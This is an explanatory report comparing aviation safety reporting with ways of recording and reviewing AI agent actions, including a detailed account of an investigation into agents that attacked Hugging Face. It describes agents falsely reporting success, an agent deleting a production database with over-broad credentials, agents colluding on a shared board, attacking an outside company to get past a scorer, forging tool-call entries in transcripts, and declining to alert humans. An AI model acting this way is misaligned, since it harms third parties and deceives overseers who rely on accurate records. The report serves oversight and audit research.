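Pilots and airlines most readily blame gaps in reporting on fear of punishment. The FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011) reports that when the agency asked US airlines about the difficulties of running ASAP, they most often answered that employees feared reprisals or lacked trust. Pilots at several large airlines, including American and Delta, left the programme for a time because of disagreements over how the airlines treated pilots who had filed reports.

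*Australian Flight Crews' Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies* surveyed 270 pilots based in Australia. A "just culture" is a policy of not blaming people who report honest mistakes, while still punishing reckless behaviour. Of the pilots surveyed, 54% lacked confidence in their employer's just culture and had therefore withheld safety information or reported it selectively. Their main reason was fear of reprisal from the employer.

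*The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting of Safety Information*, a later survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, found that 84% trusted their airline's just culture and 33% had failed to report something or had under-reported it. The same paper gives 57% and 53% for the Australians. The 57% who trusted the policy is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper's 54% who lacked confidence in it, so the exact levels are somewhat doubtful. Legal protection may explain the difference between the two groups, as the title suggests, but they also worked for different airlines under different regulators, and a survey can't isolate the effect of the law.

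Formal protections may not be enough to keep people reporting. In *Inconvenient truths* (2022), Whittingham, who runs the UK Flight Safety Committee, describes regulators' concern that voluntary reporting had fallen more than the pandemic's drop in flying would explain.

*Influencing factors on error reporting in aviation* (Sieberichs and Kluge, 2018) used written scenarios to study what makes pilots more or less likely to report an event. According to Nichanian and colleagues' summary, pilots were more willing to report problems that came from outside, such as weather, procedures or equipment, than their own errors, which looks like self-protection. They were also more willing to report events that they thought carried a high risk. Both findings concern events that pilots know about, so neither covers events they never noticed.

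Pilots may leave out some events because they didn't notice them. The pilot with 38 years' experience who flew seven low approaches remembered none of them. Precursors to runway excursions may be especially easy to miss because they occur during take-off and landing, when crews are busiest, and set off fewer cockpit warnings than events that might lead to a collision with terrain.

The Cranfield data can't distinguish between these reasons for silence. If a crew lands fast and uses most of the runway, the captain might keep quiet to avoid blame, think the landing too ordinary to report, or not realise how little runway was left. In each case, the landing would add one event to the same cell of the table, for events recorded but not reported.

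The data show that the airline's severity score doesn't by itself determine whether pilots report an event. If it did, pilots would report more runway excursions. This doesn't refute Sieberichs and Kluge, whose finding was about the risk that pilots perceive. The airline's software calculates its score after the flight, and a pilot may have judged the same event quite differently.

The difference in reporting between mid-air collisions and runway excursions is consistent with pilots protecting themselves, since another aircraft is an outside threat and a fast landing is usually the crew's own doing. But an order from the collision-avoidance system is also impossible to miss and mandatory to report, and any of these factors could explain the difference.

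The share of loss-of-control events with a report rose during the pandemic, from 13% in the first of the study's three periods to 36% in the last. The share for terrain events rose from 17% to 31%. Nichanian and colleagues see this as a sign that pilots and the airline had adapted. The last period contains only 58 loss-of-control events and 29 terrain events, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The share for runway excursions stayed between 4% and 5% throughout. Whatever increased reporting of the other events apparently didn't affect these, which would make sense if crews often failed to notice them, or noticed them but considered them routine.

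Researchers could investigate why pilots leave errors out of their reports by comparing events that differ in only one respect. For example, they could compare equally severe handling errors that pilots had no duty to report. If pilots reported these much more often when a cockpit warning had sounded, that would suggest many of the unreported errors had gone unnoticed. If an airline strengthened its protection for pilots who report, and reports of handling errors rose while reports of bad weather didn't, fear would be the likelier reason pilots had left errors out.

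*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* analyses 2,208 voluntary reports from European pilots and finds that the number of reports varied with the type of error behind the incident. Opportunities to learn were especially scarce when the cause was a poor decision. This gap is serious because flight data also reveal little about decisions.

An airline can have its gatekeeper call the crew and ask whether they noticed the event. But a pilot who fears blame has a reason to say no, and the airline can't use the recording to disprove that answer unless the aircraft warned the crew at the time.

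## Action logs: recording what an agent did outside its reach

An AI agent may be able to rewrite the record of its own actions if its operators keep that record within its reach, whereas a pilot can't rewrite the recorded airspeed. The law leaves operators a good deal of choice. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

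### Four records of one deletion

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove leftover test tables from a staging database, a copy that developers use for testing. The agent's connection actually leads to the production database, which serves customers, and the agent deletes the table of live bookings. Four records might then contain these entries, all of them invented:

| Where the record is | Entry |
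|---|---|
| A notes file in the agent's workspace | "Removed the old test table. Staging is clean." |
| The software that runs the agent | 14:02:07, tool `run_sql`, statement `DROP TABLE bookings`, reply "OK" |
| A gateway that tool calls pass through | 14:02:07, agent `cleanup-3`, key `deploy`, destination production, `DROP TABLE bookings`, allowed, no human approval |
| The database | 14:02:07, user `deploy`, database production, `DROP TABLE bookings`, completed |

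The notes are wrong because the agent mistook production for staging. The running software's entry is accurate but doesn't show which database received the statement, which the gateway and the database both record. But the database identifies the sender only by login, so if people and other agents share that login, nobody can tell from the database's entry who deleted the table.

The four questions from the start of this report give different answers for each place:

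| Record | Who writes it | Who can alter it | Who is likely to read it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | The agent | The agent | The user, or the agent's next session | Whatever the agent omitted or misunderstood |
| Running software | That software | Anyone who controls the machine, sometimes including the agent | Developers looking for a fault | Calls it failed to save, and effects beyond the tool's reply |
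| Gateway | The gateway program | The gateway's administrators | Security staff and auditors | Actions that took another route |
| System acted upon | That system | Its administrators, or an agent with their rights | Administrators after an incident | The request behind the action, and often which agent made it |

In practice, people mostly rely on the software that runs an agent, called a harness, to record its actions. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. These records can lose content without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness refused them and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. This fault, or a similar one involving rejected arguments, affected 19 of 28 runs with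 one model, and each record looked complete. The refused calls never ran, so these records lost what the model attempted but nothing it did.

A gateway can record a call even if the harness doesn't, but an agent that can run commands may be able to reach the database without going through the gateway. Delayed actions are also hard to trace. An agent might write a script that another program runs overnight, and the deletion would then appear to come from that program. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a tool that labels the files and network connections an agent has used, so that investigators can trace a later action back to the exchange with the model that led to it. The tool slowed the system by less than 8% on average.

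The hardest record for an agent to falsify is the one kept by the system it acts on, provided the agent lacks administrator rights there. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that outside services also sign a receipt for each request, using a key that neither the agent nor its operator holds. The receipt would give the time, the type of action, whether it succeeded, and fingerprints of the request and the reply. Figuera acknowledges that an action involving no outside service would produce no receipt, that a service could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

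Receipts matter most when the agent's owner distrusts the company operating it. If that company also runs the database, the database's log isn't independent of the company, even if it is independent of the agent.

Comparing records written by different systems can also expose a false approval. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email went out. The firm's policy also requires a permission for each such email, but the server that issues permissions has none for this one. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. An auditor who had only the agent's log would have seen what looked like an approval.

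### How a hash chain works

Someone could still edit any of these records later. Many designs guard against this with a hash chain, an idea that *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a tiny change gives a completely different one.

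*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a log kept on a different machine from the agent, calculates each row's fingerprint from three things:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, i is the row's number, eᵢ is its content and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous row's fingerprint. With shortened, invented fingerprints, the deletion might produce this chain:

1. Row 1 records that the agent listed the tables. The software combines a fixed starting value, the number 1 and this content, and gets 7f3a.
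2. Row 2 records `DROP TABLE bookings`. The software combines 7f3a, the number 2 and this content, and gets c21e.
3. Row 3 records that the agent disconnected. The software combines c21e, the number 3 and this content, and gets 90bd.
4. Later, a verifier repeats the calculation from the start and compares each result with the stored fingerprint.

If someone changes row 2 to `DROP TABLE old_test`, its fingerprint will no longer be c21e. Replacing c21e with the new value isn't enough, because row 3 depends on the old one. The forger has to recalculate the fingerprint of every row from the change onwards.

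Anyone with full control of the log can do that. *BioFirewall* (2026) also points out that someone could cut rows off the end, because the remaining rows would still form a valid chain. Giving a copy of the latest fingerprint and the row count to someone who can't alter the log addresses both problems. A verifier with that copy can tell whether anyone has since changed, removed or reordered the rows it covers.

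A hash chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that every action was recorded. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with a harness called aider. They added a hash chain to its record, then made aider falsify the record as it ran. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

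The researchers detected all 28 falsehoods by using software to compare the harness's record with a ledger kept outside the harness. The ledger logged the messages to and from the model, the programs that started and the files that changed. An item found only in the ledger suggested an omission, while one found only in the harness's record suggested a fabrication. In another test, with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 honest records.

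### A flight recorder for agents

In 2017, before today's agents existed, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed giving robots a kind of flight recorder. Their "ethical black box" would continuously record sensor readings and internal states so that investigators could work out why a robot had caused an accident.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a version for agents that use software tools. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and saves an event with eight parts. For the deleted table, these might be:

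- **Intent:** the model proposed `DROP TABLE bookings`.
- **Policy evaluation:** a rule on database access allowed it.
- **Human approval:** none.
- **Execution:** the exact command that the tool received.
- **Effects:** the database replied that it had deleted the table.
- **Context:** the sources that the agent had consulted, and the fact that it was working in production.
- **Code:** fingerprints of the versions of the agent and its tools.
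- **Delegation:** no other agent had requested the action.

"Intent" here means only the proposed action. The designers leave out the chain of thought because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers from logging it. Like a quick access recorder, this recorder stores what happened without the reasons.

The recorder links events in a hash chain and groups them into batches, typically of 100. It reduces each batch to a single fingerprint using a Merkle tree, a structure that lets someone prove an event belongs to the batch without revealing the other events. It then publishes each batch's fingerprint on a public blockchain, which neither side in a dispute controls.

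To test these protections, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows how many of the ten attempts each version detected:

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and publication |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Editing an event | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleting an event | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swapping the order | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0 | 0 | 10 |

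The chain didn't detect changes to the last event because no later row depended on it. It also couldn't expose a second version of the log, since each version was internally consistent. Ordinary logging detected nothing. The perfect scores depend on the verifier holding fingerprints that the attacker can't replace. An attacker who has taken over the machine can still write false new entries.

The overhead is low. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event. Ordinary logging already took 20, so the increase was about 27, although the paper presents all 48 as added time. Each event needed 512 bytes instead of 272. Roughly one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the software had to close a batch and sign its fingerprint. Publishing the batches for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 at the fees the researchers assumed.

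The evidence that the recorder helps investigators is weaker. A plain-text search for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured fields returned just the correct one. But the researchers had planted the failures and chosen the questions, and plain-text search is a weak baseline. Nearly all the events were artificial. The 38 real ones came from five coding runs and were used to check speed and storage.

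Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they don't promise a complete record. An agent that can reach the database by a route the recorder doesn't cover can delete a table unrecorded, whereas a pilot can't lower the flaps without moving the part that the sensor measures.

### The crew's logbook

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, argues that even a signed agent log is closer to a logbook written by the crew than to a sealed flight recorder, because everything in it comes from software the operator controls. The signature shows that someone with the right key produced the record, but not which software used the key. An operator could secretly replace an audited model with another, and the log would still be correctly signed. Sokolov considers a flight recorder more trustworthy because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

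This describes a crash recorder better than a quick access recorder. Airlines read their own quick access data and learn from it, because the pilots don't write it. Similarly, a company that wants to learn from its own agents' mistakes mainly needs a log that the agents can't alter. A regulator or customer who distrusts the company needs a log that the company can't alter either, which Sokolov's proposal is meant to provide.

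He would add a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module to the evidence. It would work as follows:

1. While the computer starts, the chip stores fingerprints of the software being loaded, ideally including the model.
2. When the agent completes an action, an independent verifier sends a new random number.
3. The chip signs a statement that combines the stored fingerprints, the random number and a fingerprint of the action's recorded outcome.
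4. The verifier checks that the software fingerprints match the approved ones and that the random number is the one it sent.

Sokolov tested this on a single computer using a program that imitates the chip. The verifier accepted a correct, fresh statement and reported a mismatch when he changed the model's fingerprint. It classed a replayed statement as expired and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine statement.

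The test shows that the steps fit together, but because it used an imitation chip, it can't show that the scheme would resist a real attacker. It also used a simplified program as the verifier, a synthetic action record, and a made-up model fingerprint instead of one calculated from a model's files. With real hardware, people would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the verifier instead of the operator. Real hardware also wouldn't catch the mistake in the database example, because every check would pass if the approved model deleted the wrong table on an approved computer.

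However, attestation could help make logs more complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using it on the gateway so that an outsider could confirm that the operator hadn't disabled recording. An agent would then find it harder to act without leaving a log entry.

### Outcome checks as sensors

An outcome check, such as querying the database to see whether the bookings still exist, is the closest thing an agent's overseers have to an airspeed sensor.

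Like a sensor, a check on an agent's actions has to measure the right quantity. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that tried to switch off a user's automatic email reply. The agent stored the word "False" as text where the system needed the logical value false, then reported success. Only a check that distinguished the two types of data revealed the error. A check can also look for damage elsewhere. *LegacyWorld* (2026) compares files and databases before and after a run, and requires that the intended change is present and the rest of the monitored data is unchanged.

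The timing of a check also matters. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports a test in which a hidden process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, each time after making a successful test entry in the brief interval before the fault returned. The outcome checks failed all 11 runs, but a single check made during such an interval could have wrongly passed one.

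*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) measured the effect of timing in tests on a live data-storage service. Agents had 30 seconds to copy a file to a named site or delete it from every site, while a separate program read the service's state every three seconds. With no fault introduced, 23 of 56 copying attempts missed the deadline. The agents claimed success in 21 of these, while a single reading taken when the agent reported would have wrongly passed only one. Deletion was harder to judge, as 16 of 56 attempts failed, the agents claimed success in 12, and a single reading would have passed 9. Those nine deletions had probably finished late, since a reading that met the full condition before the deadline would have counted as a success.

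The researchers then prevented agents from declaring a task complete until the program had confirmed it. They ran 112 copying tasks, half of them with a deliberate delay in the service. In 109 tasks, the program confirmed the copy, often after a retry or a longer wait, and later readings contradicted none of these confirmations. The other three were openly marked as unconfirmed. But the program checked only the size of the copied file, so it would have accepted a corrupted file of the right size.

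A much smaller and less formal experiment gives a starker picture of what happens without such a check. A developer working alone gave a browser agent four tasks and ran each 20 times with two models, making 160 runs. The developer fixed a success condition for each task in advance, hid it from the agent, and tested the page against it after the agent had stopped. These are the runs in which the agent claimed success but the page showed that it had failed:

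| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach a set number of page elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Use dynamic controls | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete items until one remains | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

That makes 91 false claims of success, and no agent admitted failure in any of the 160 runs. The developer concluded that every failure had been labelled a success. This is true of every failed run in which the agent gave a verdict, but another five runs of the deletion task reached the step limit without one.

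The hidden condition is a strength because the agent couldn't tailor its work to it, but it may also be a weakness. When both models fail a task almost every time, the check may have measured something slightly different from what the instructions described. Twenty repetitions of one task are also weak evidence about other tasks. The developer wrote the tasks, the checks and the analysis, and found five measurement errors along the way. The experiment has not been peer-reviewed or independently replicated.

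The developer's separate tests of a third model on the login task show why an outcome check can reveal more than an action log. In one run, the agent logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as proof of success, then clicked it and reported that it had logged in. An action log would contain four successful clicks and entries, while the state of the page showed that the agent had logged itself out. This model failed the task in 34 of 89 runs, but nobody can repeat the test because the provider has since withdrawn the model.

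Agents sometimes admit failure. When the developer deliberately ended the login session partway through, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs from eight families of models and used the final state of the system to identify 1,730 failures. The agent claimed success in 36% of the failures and acknowledged the problem in 44%, and the rest were unclear. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where a simulated customer could check the result. So the absence of admitted failures in the 160 runs probably reflects those tasks and models more than agents in general.

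### Meaning, reasons and permitted harm

Even an accurate log may not show what an action meant. The entry for `DROP TABLE bookings` would be identical whether the table held live reservations or old test data. *AgentSight* (2025) uses the term "semantic gap" for the distance between an agent's purpose and the computer operations it triggers, and proposes using another language model to interpret the two together. Outcome checks have a similar limit. *Thinkingbox*, a set of 507 simulated business tasks described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), compares the final database with the correct one. But 30 of the tasks also need a judgement about the agent's final response that can't be made from the database.

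Action logs also usually omit the reasons for an action. An investigator can see from the gateway's entry that the agent sent the deletion to production, but not whether it misread the database's name, followed an ambiguous instruction or never checked. A transcript might show which, if it includes the chain of thought and the agent hasn't altered it.

Some harmful actions look proper in a log because the agent had permission to take them. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to the founder's account in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in staging when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token meant for a limited purpose but with much broader permissions. With a single request to the company's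 cloud provider, the agent deleted a storage volume that also held the backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental firms lost reservations and that some couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

A gateway log of that request would have shown a valid token and a permitted action, and the provider's log would have shown a successful deletion. An airline can flag every approach above a certain speed, but a monitor that flagged every deletion of a storage volume would also flag routine deletions of empty ones. To recognise this deletion as dangerous, a monitor would have needed to know what the volume contained.

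## Transcript review: reading the full record of a run

Unlike the gateway's log, a transcript can show why an agent deleted the live bookings table. Suppose the user asked the agent to clean up staging, a tool's output named the production database, and the agent then wrote "this is staging, safe to delete". An investigator can see from the transcript that the instruction was clear and that the agent misread the output.

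Since few people have time to read every transcript in full, reviewers have to choose what to look at.

### How a review is done

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts of database work and wants to know how often its agents delete something they shouldn't. Its reviewers might proceed like this:

1. They choose which runs to examine. A random sample lets them estimate how common the fault is. Runs that customers have complained about will contain more faults, but they can't give a rate.
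2. They search for fixed text such as `DROP TABLE`. This is quick and repeatable, but it misses deletions made with a different command.
3. They have a language model read each transcript and answer a question, such as whether the agent deleted anything the user hadn't asked it to. The model can recognise a deletion however the agent made it, but it will also raise false alarms and miss real cases.
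4. They read the flagged passages themselves, with enough of the surrounding run to understand them. They also read some runs that the model passed, to find out what it misses.
5. They trace the agent's claims back to its actions. "Staging is clean" should lead to a tool call that removed a table from staging, but here it leads to one that ran in production.

Reviewers usually go round this loop several times, because a case that someone finds by reading often suggests a new search.

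### METR's catalogue

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, had listed 44 incidents in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* as of June 2026. In each, an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR grades each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Both occurred in 25 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if people had applied it.

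The catalogue can't show how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that amounted to cheating and kept the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, and 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. This may be only because Anthropic describes its incidents in more detail than other companies do.

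Using these incidents to judge whether agents can cover their tracks is also problematic, because METR could not have catalogued an incident if the agent had removed every trace of it. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much more severe incidents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs were unintentionally impossible to crack in the specified way.

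*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Some agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

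OpenAI's systems saved transcripts throughout, and the evidence in them was obvious. One agent wrote in its chain of thought when it found the board, "We've found other agents!" But according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had carried out the attack. As with the Bedford jet, nobody had looked at the recording in time.

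OpenAI had an earlier chance to learn about the messages. On 26 June, an agent gained administrator rights over the package store. After the store failed on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests, addressed the vulnerability and switched to a fresh copy of the store before restarting the tests on 7 July. Agents were communicating through the new copy within a day. The transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrator rights describes other agents using the store as a bulletin board. Anyone who read it before the restart would have known to watch for messages as well as break-ins.

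Reading the transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and said the goal was to steal solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, the software that would mark their work, and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it picked one main reason for each agent, the scorer was the main reason for about 60%, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

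The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past this check. OpenAI wasn't running the check, so the agents could have simply submitted the flags. An investigator with only a list of their actions could hardly have guessed that they were trying to get past a check that didn't exist. The percentages are rough, since the investigators had no time to inspect the classifications closely and the two motives were often hard to separate.

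The chain of thought also showed that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Checking for missing transcripts

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much of the attack these covered, the investigators used the message board as a second record. They took 100 random messages, identified 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, but succeeded with only 3. OpenAI traced 6 of the 15 with a more detailed search. When it repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, it traced 25%, so by any of these counts the transcripts left out most of the attack.

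OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler rule, which was that the text had to contain the board's address. With the earlier ones, this made about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent search for the exact point at which another agent had written each one:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---:|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
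| Found neither | 1 |

(The published breakdown of the six adds up to seven, probably because one message fits two of the categories.)

Wijk and colleagues conclude that their dataset held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of that activity. A sample of 100 can't support much more precision. The usual 95% confidence interval for 93 out of 100 is about 86% to 97%, and for 99 out of 100 it starts just below 95%. The test also can't detect agents that never used this board. Some exchanged files through outside services, though the investigators' searches suggested that this was a small part of the total.

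Two of the six messages came from one agent whose computing environment had reset to an earlier state, wiping part of its transcript. The agent's memory had reverted too, and it wrote about seeing messages it didn't remember sending. Asking the agent what it had done would not have recovered the missing part, but the messages were still on the board.

The investigators used the larger set to correct at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, usually for one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

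Even the complete transcripts lacked the time of each event, which every flight recording has. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to check a clock. In tests against known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, they would contain roughly a billion words, and one person reading eight hours a day would need over 20 years to read them. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which pay for access to a model, and GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading.

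The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. For each stretch of text, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents, which the investigators call analysis agents, followed up on these results and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators themselves read selected parts of the transcripts and many of the board's messages.

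The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain. They think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them, but nobody could have read this much material in six days.

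The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to look again, said that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Its reasons included the fact that the other agents on the board had approved the behaviour. Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

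This makes some findings more secure than others. The investigators counted messages largely with text searches, which another team could repeat. Their finding that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans depends much more on the judgement of a model that was inclined to excuse the agents. The share of agents counted as "interested in tampering with transcripts" also depended on the definition. It was about 20% under a narrow reading and about 50% under earlier, looser criteria that included some tampering with the scorer.

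GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it would lie to protect other agents. They saw no sign of this, but weren't confident they would have noticed it. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" and pointed out that the agents doing the analysis were about as capable as the ones under investigation. Airlines don't have to worry about their analysis software protecting the captain, because it doesn't judge whether the captain was right to continue.

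### False entries in the transcripts

On their third visit, the investigators learned that in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had interfered with its tool calls so that the transcript showed a false command or result. As far as they could find, all of these cases were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a trivial command appeared to return a word that it couldn't have produced.

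In the cases the investigators saw, the agents always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. But a false entry written for a scorer will mislead a human reader just as well.

The true number is probably higher than 96. An earlier sweep for deception found none of the falsified entries, and the sweep designed to find them still missed some, including those of the agent that founded the message board. More thorough falsification might leave nothing to find. Wijk and colleagues argue that going from crude tests to undetectable forgery would have required a large advance, and that they would expect to have seen some attempts in between. This seems reasonable for the week they studied, though it relies on a search they know is incomplete.

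Some agents also tried to remove old entries by editing or deleting log files they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, which came from a separate recording system. The investigators found no case in which an agent had changed an earlier entry in those transcripts. Like a hash chain, the separate system protected only old entries, and new ones could still be false.

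Surprisingly, the agents showed almost no sign of disguising their chains of thought, and a search for attempts to do so found none. They openly discussed their plans to falsify tool calls. A reviewer could therefore sometimes learn from an agent's reasoning that its recorded actions were unreliable, even though actions are usually assumed to be the safer evidence.

METR's catalogue recorded no effective erasure of evidence in 44 earlier incidents. The falsified tool calls don't strictly contradict this, because they were tests and the agents left earlier entries intact. But they make it much less safe to assume that the next transcript will be accurate. In an October 2026 post summarised in its *Updates*, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record and display agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure.

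### Agents that considered alerting a human

One of the twelve sweeps looked for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack, or considered doing so. It returned ten passages from about 1,300 transcripts, some of them false alarms. The investigators counted between three and six agents that had considered warning a human, none of which went on to do so.

According to an analysis agent, agents didn't tell a human mainly because reporting wasn't part of their task and they saw no easy way to reach anyone. One agent noticed exposed credentials, considered reporting them, and decided that this wasn't its job. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority. Another concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of the attack, but it didn't tell a human either.

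An action log would have shown only that no warning was sent. The transcripts showed that a few agents had considered sending one, and that at least some of these believed they had no way to do it. Their failure to report is therefore poor evidence about what agents would do if they knew they had a reporting channel like the one pilots have, with a form to fill in and an office that will read it.

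### Who controls the record

OpenAI held the evidence and decided how outsiders could use it. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them. The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

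The dates chosen for the review left out 13 to 19 July. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that by OpenAI's own account, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters during that period. This also makes the evidence about the previous week less certain, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained rights that might have let them edit or delete old messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but they had no transcripts from those later days to check.

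OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

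The Indian Express objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms and that the full story might still be unknown. The investigators answer some of these objections in their report. They took no payment apart from the API credits, and they describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, and it supplied the data that filled the gaps in their earlier drafts. The investigators also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced how they drafted and redacted it, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

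The report includes enough embarrassing details about OpenAI to make this believable. But their assurance covers only the seven questions, which leave out the ones that matter most for preventing another incident.

An air-accident investigator works under quite different terms:

| | Hugging Face investigation | NTSB accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI, by agreement with the investigators | The NTSB |
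| Who holds the recordings? | OpenAI, which supplied copies | The NTSB, which reads the recorders in its own laboratory |
| Can investigators compel evidence? | No | Yes, by subpoena |
| Who decides what to publish? | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The NTSB, within limits set by law |

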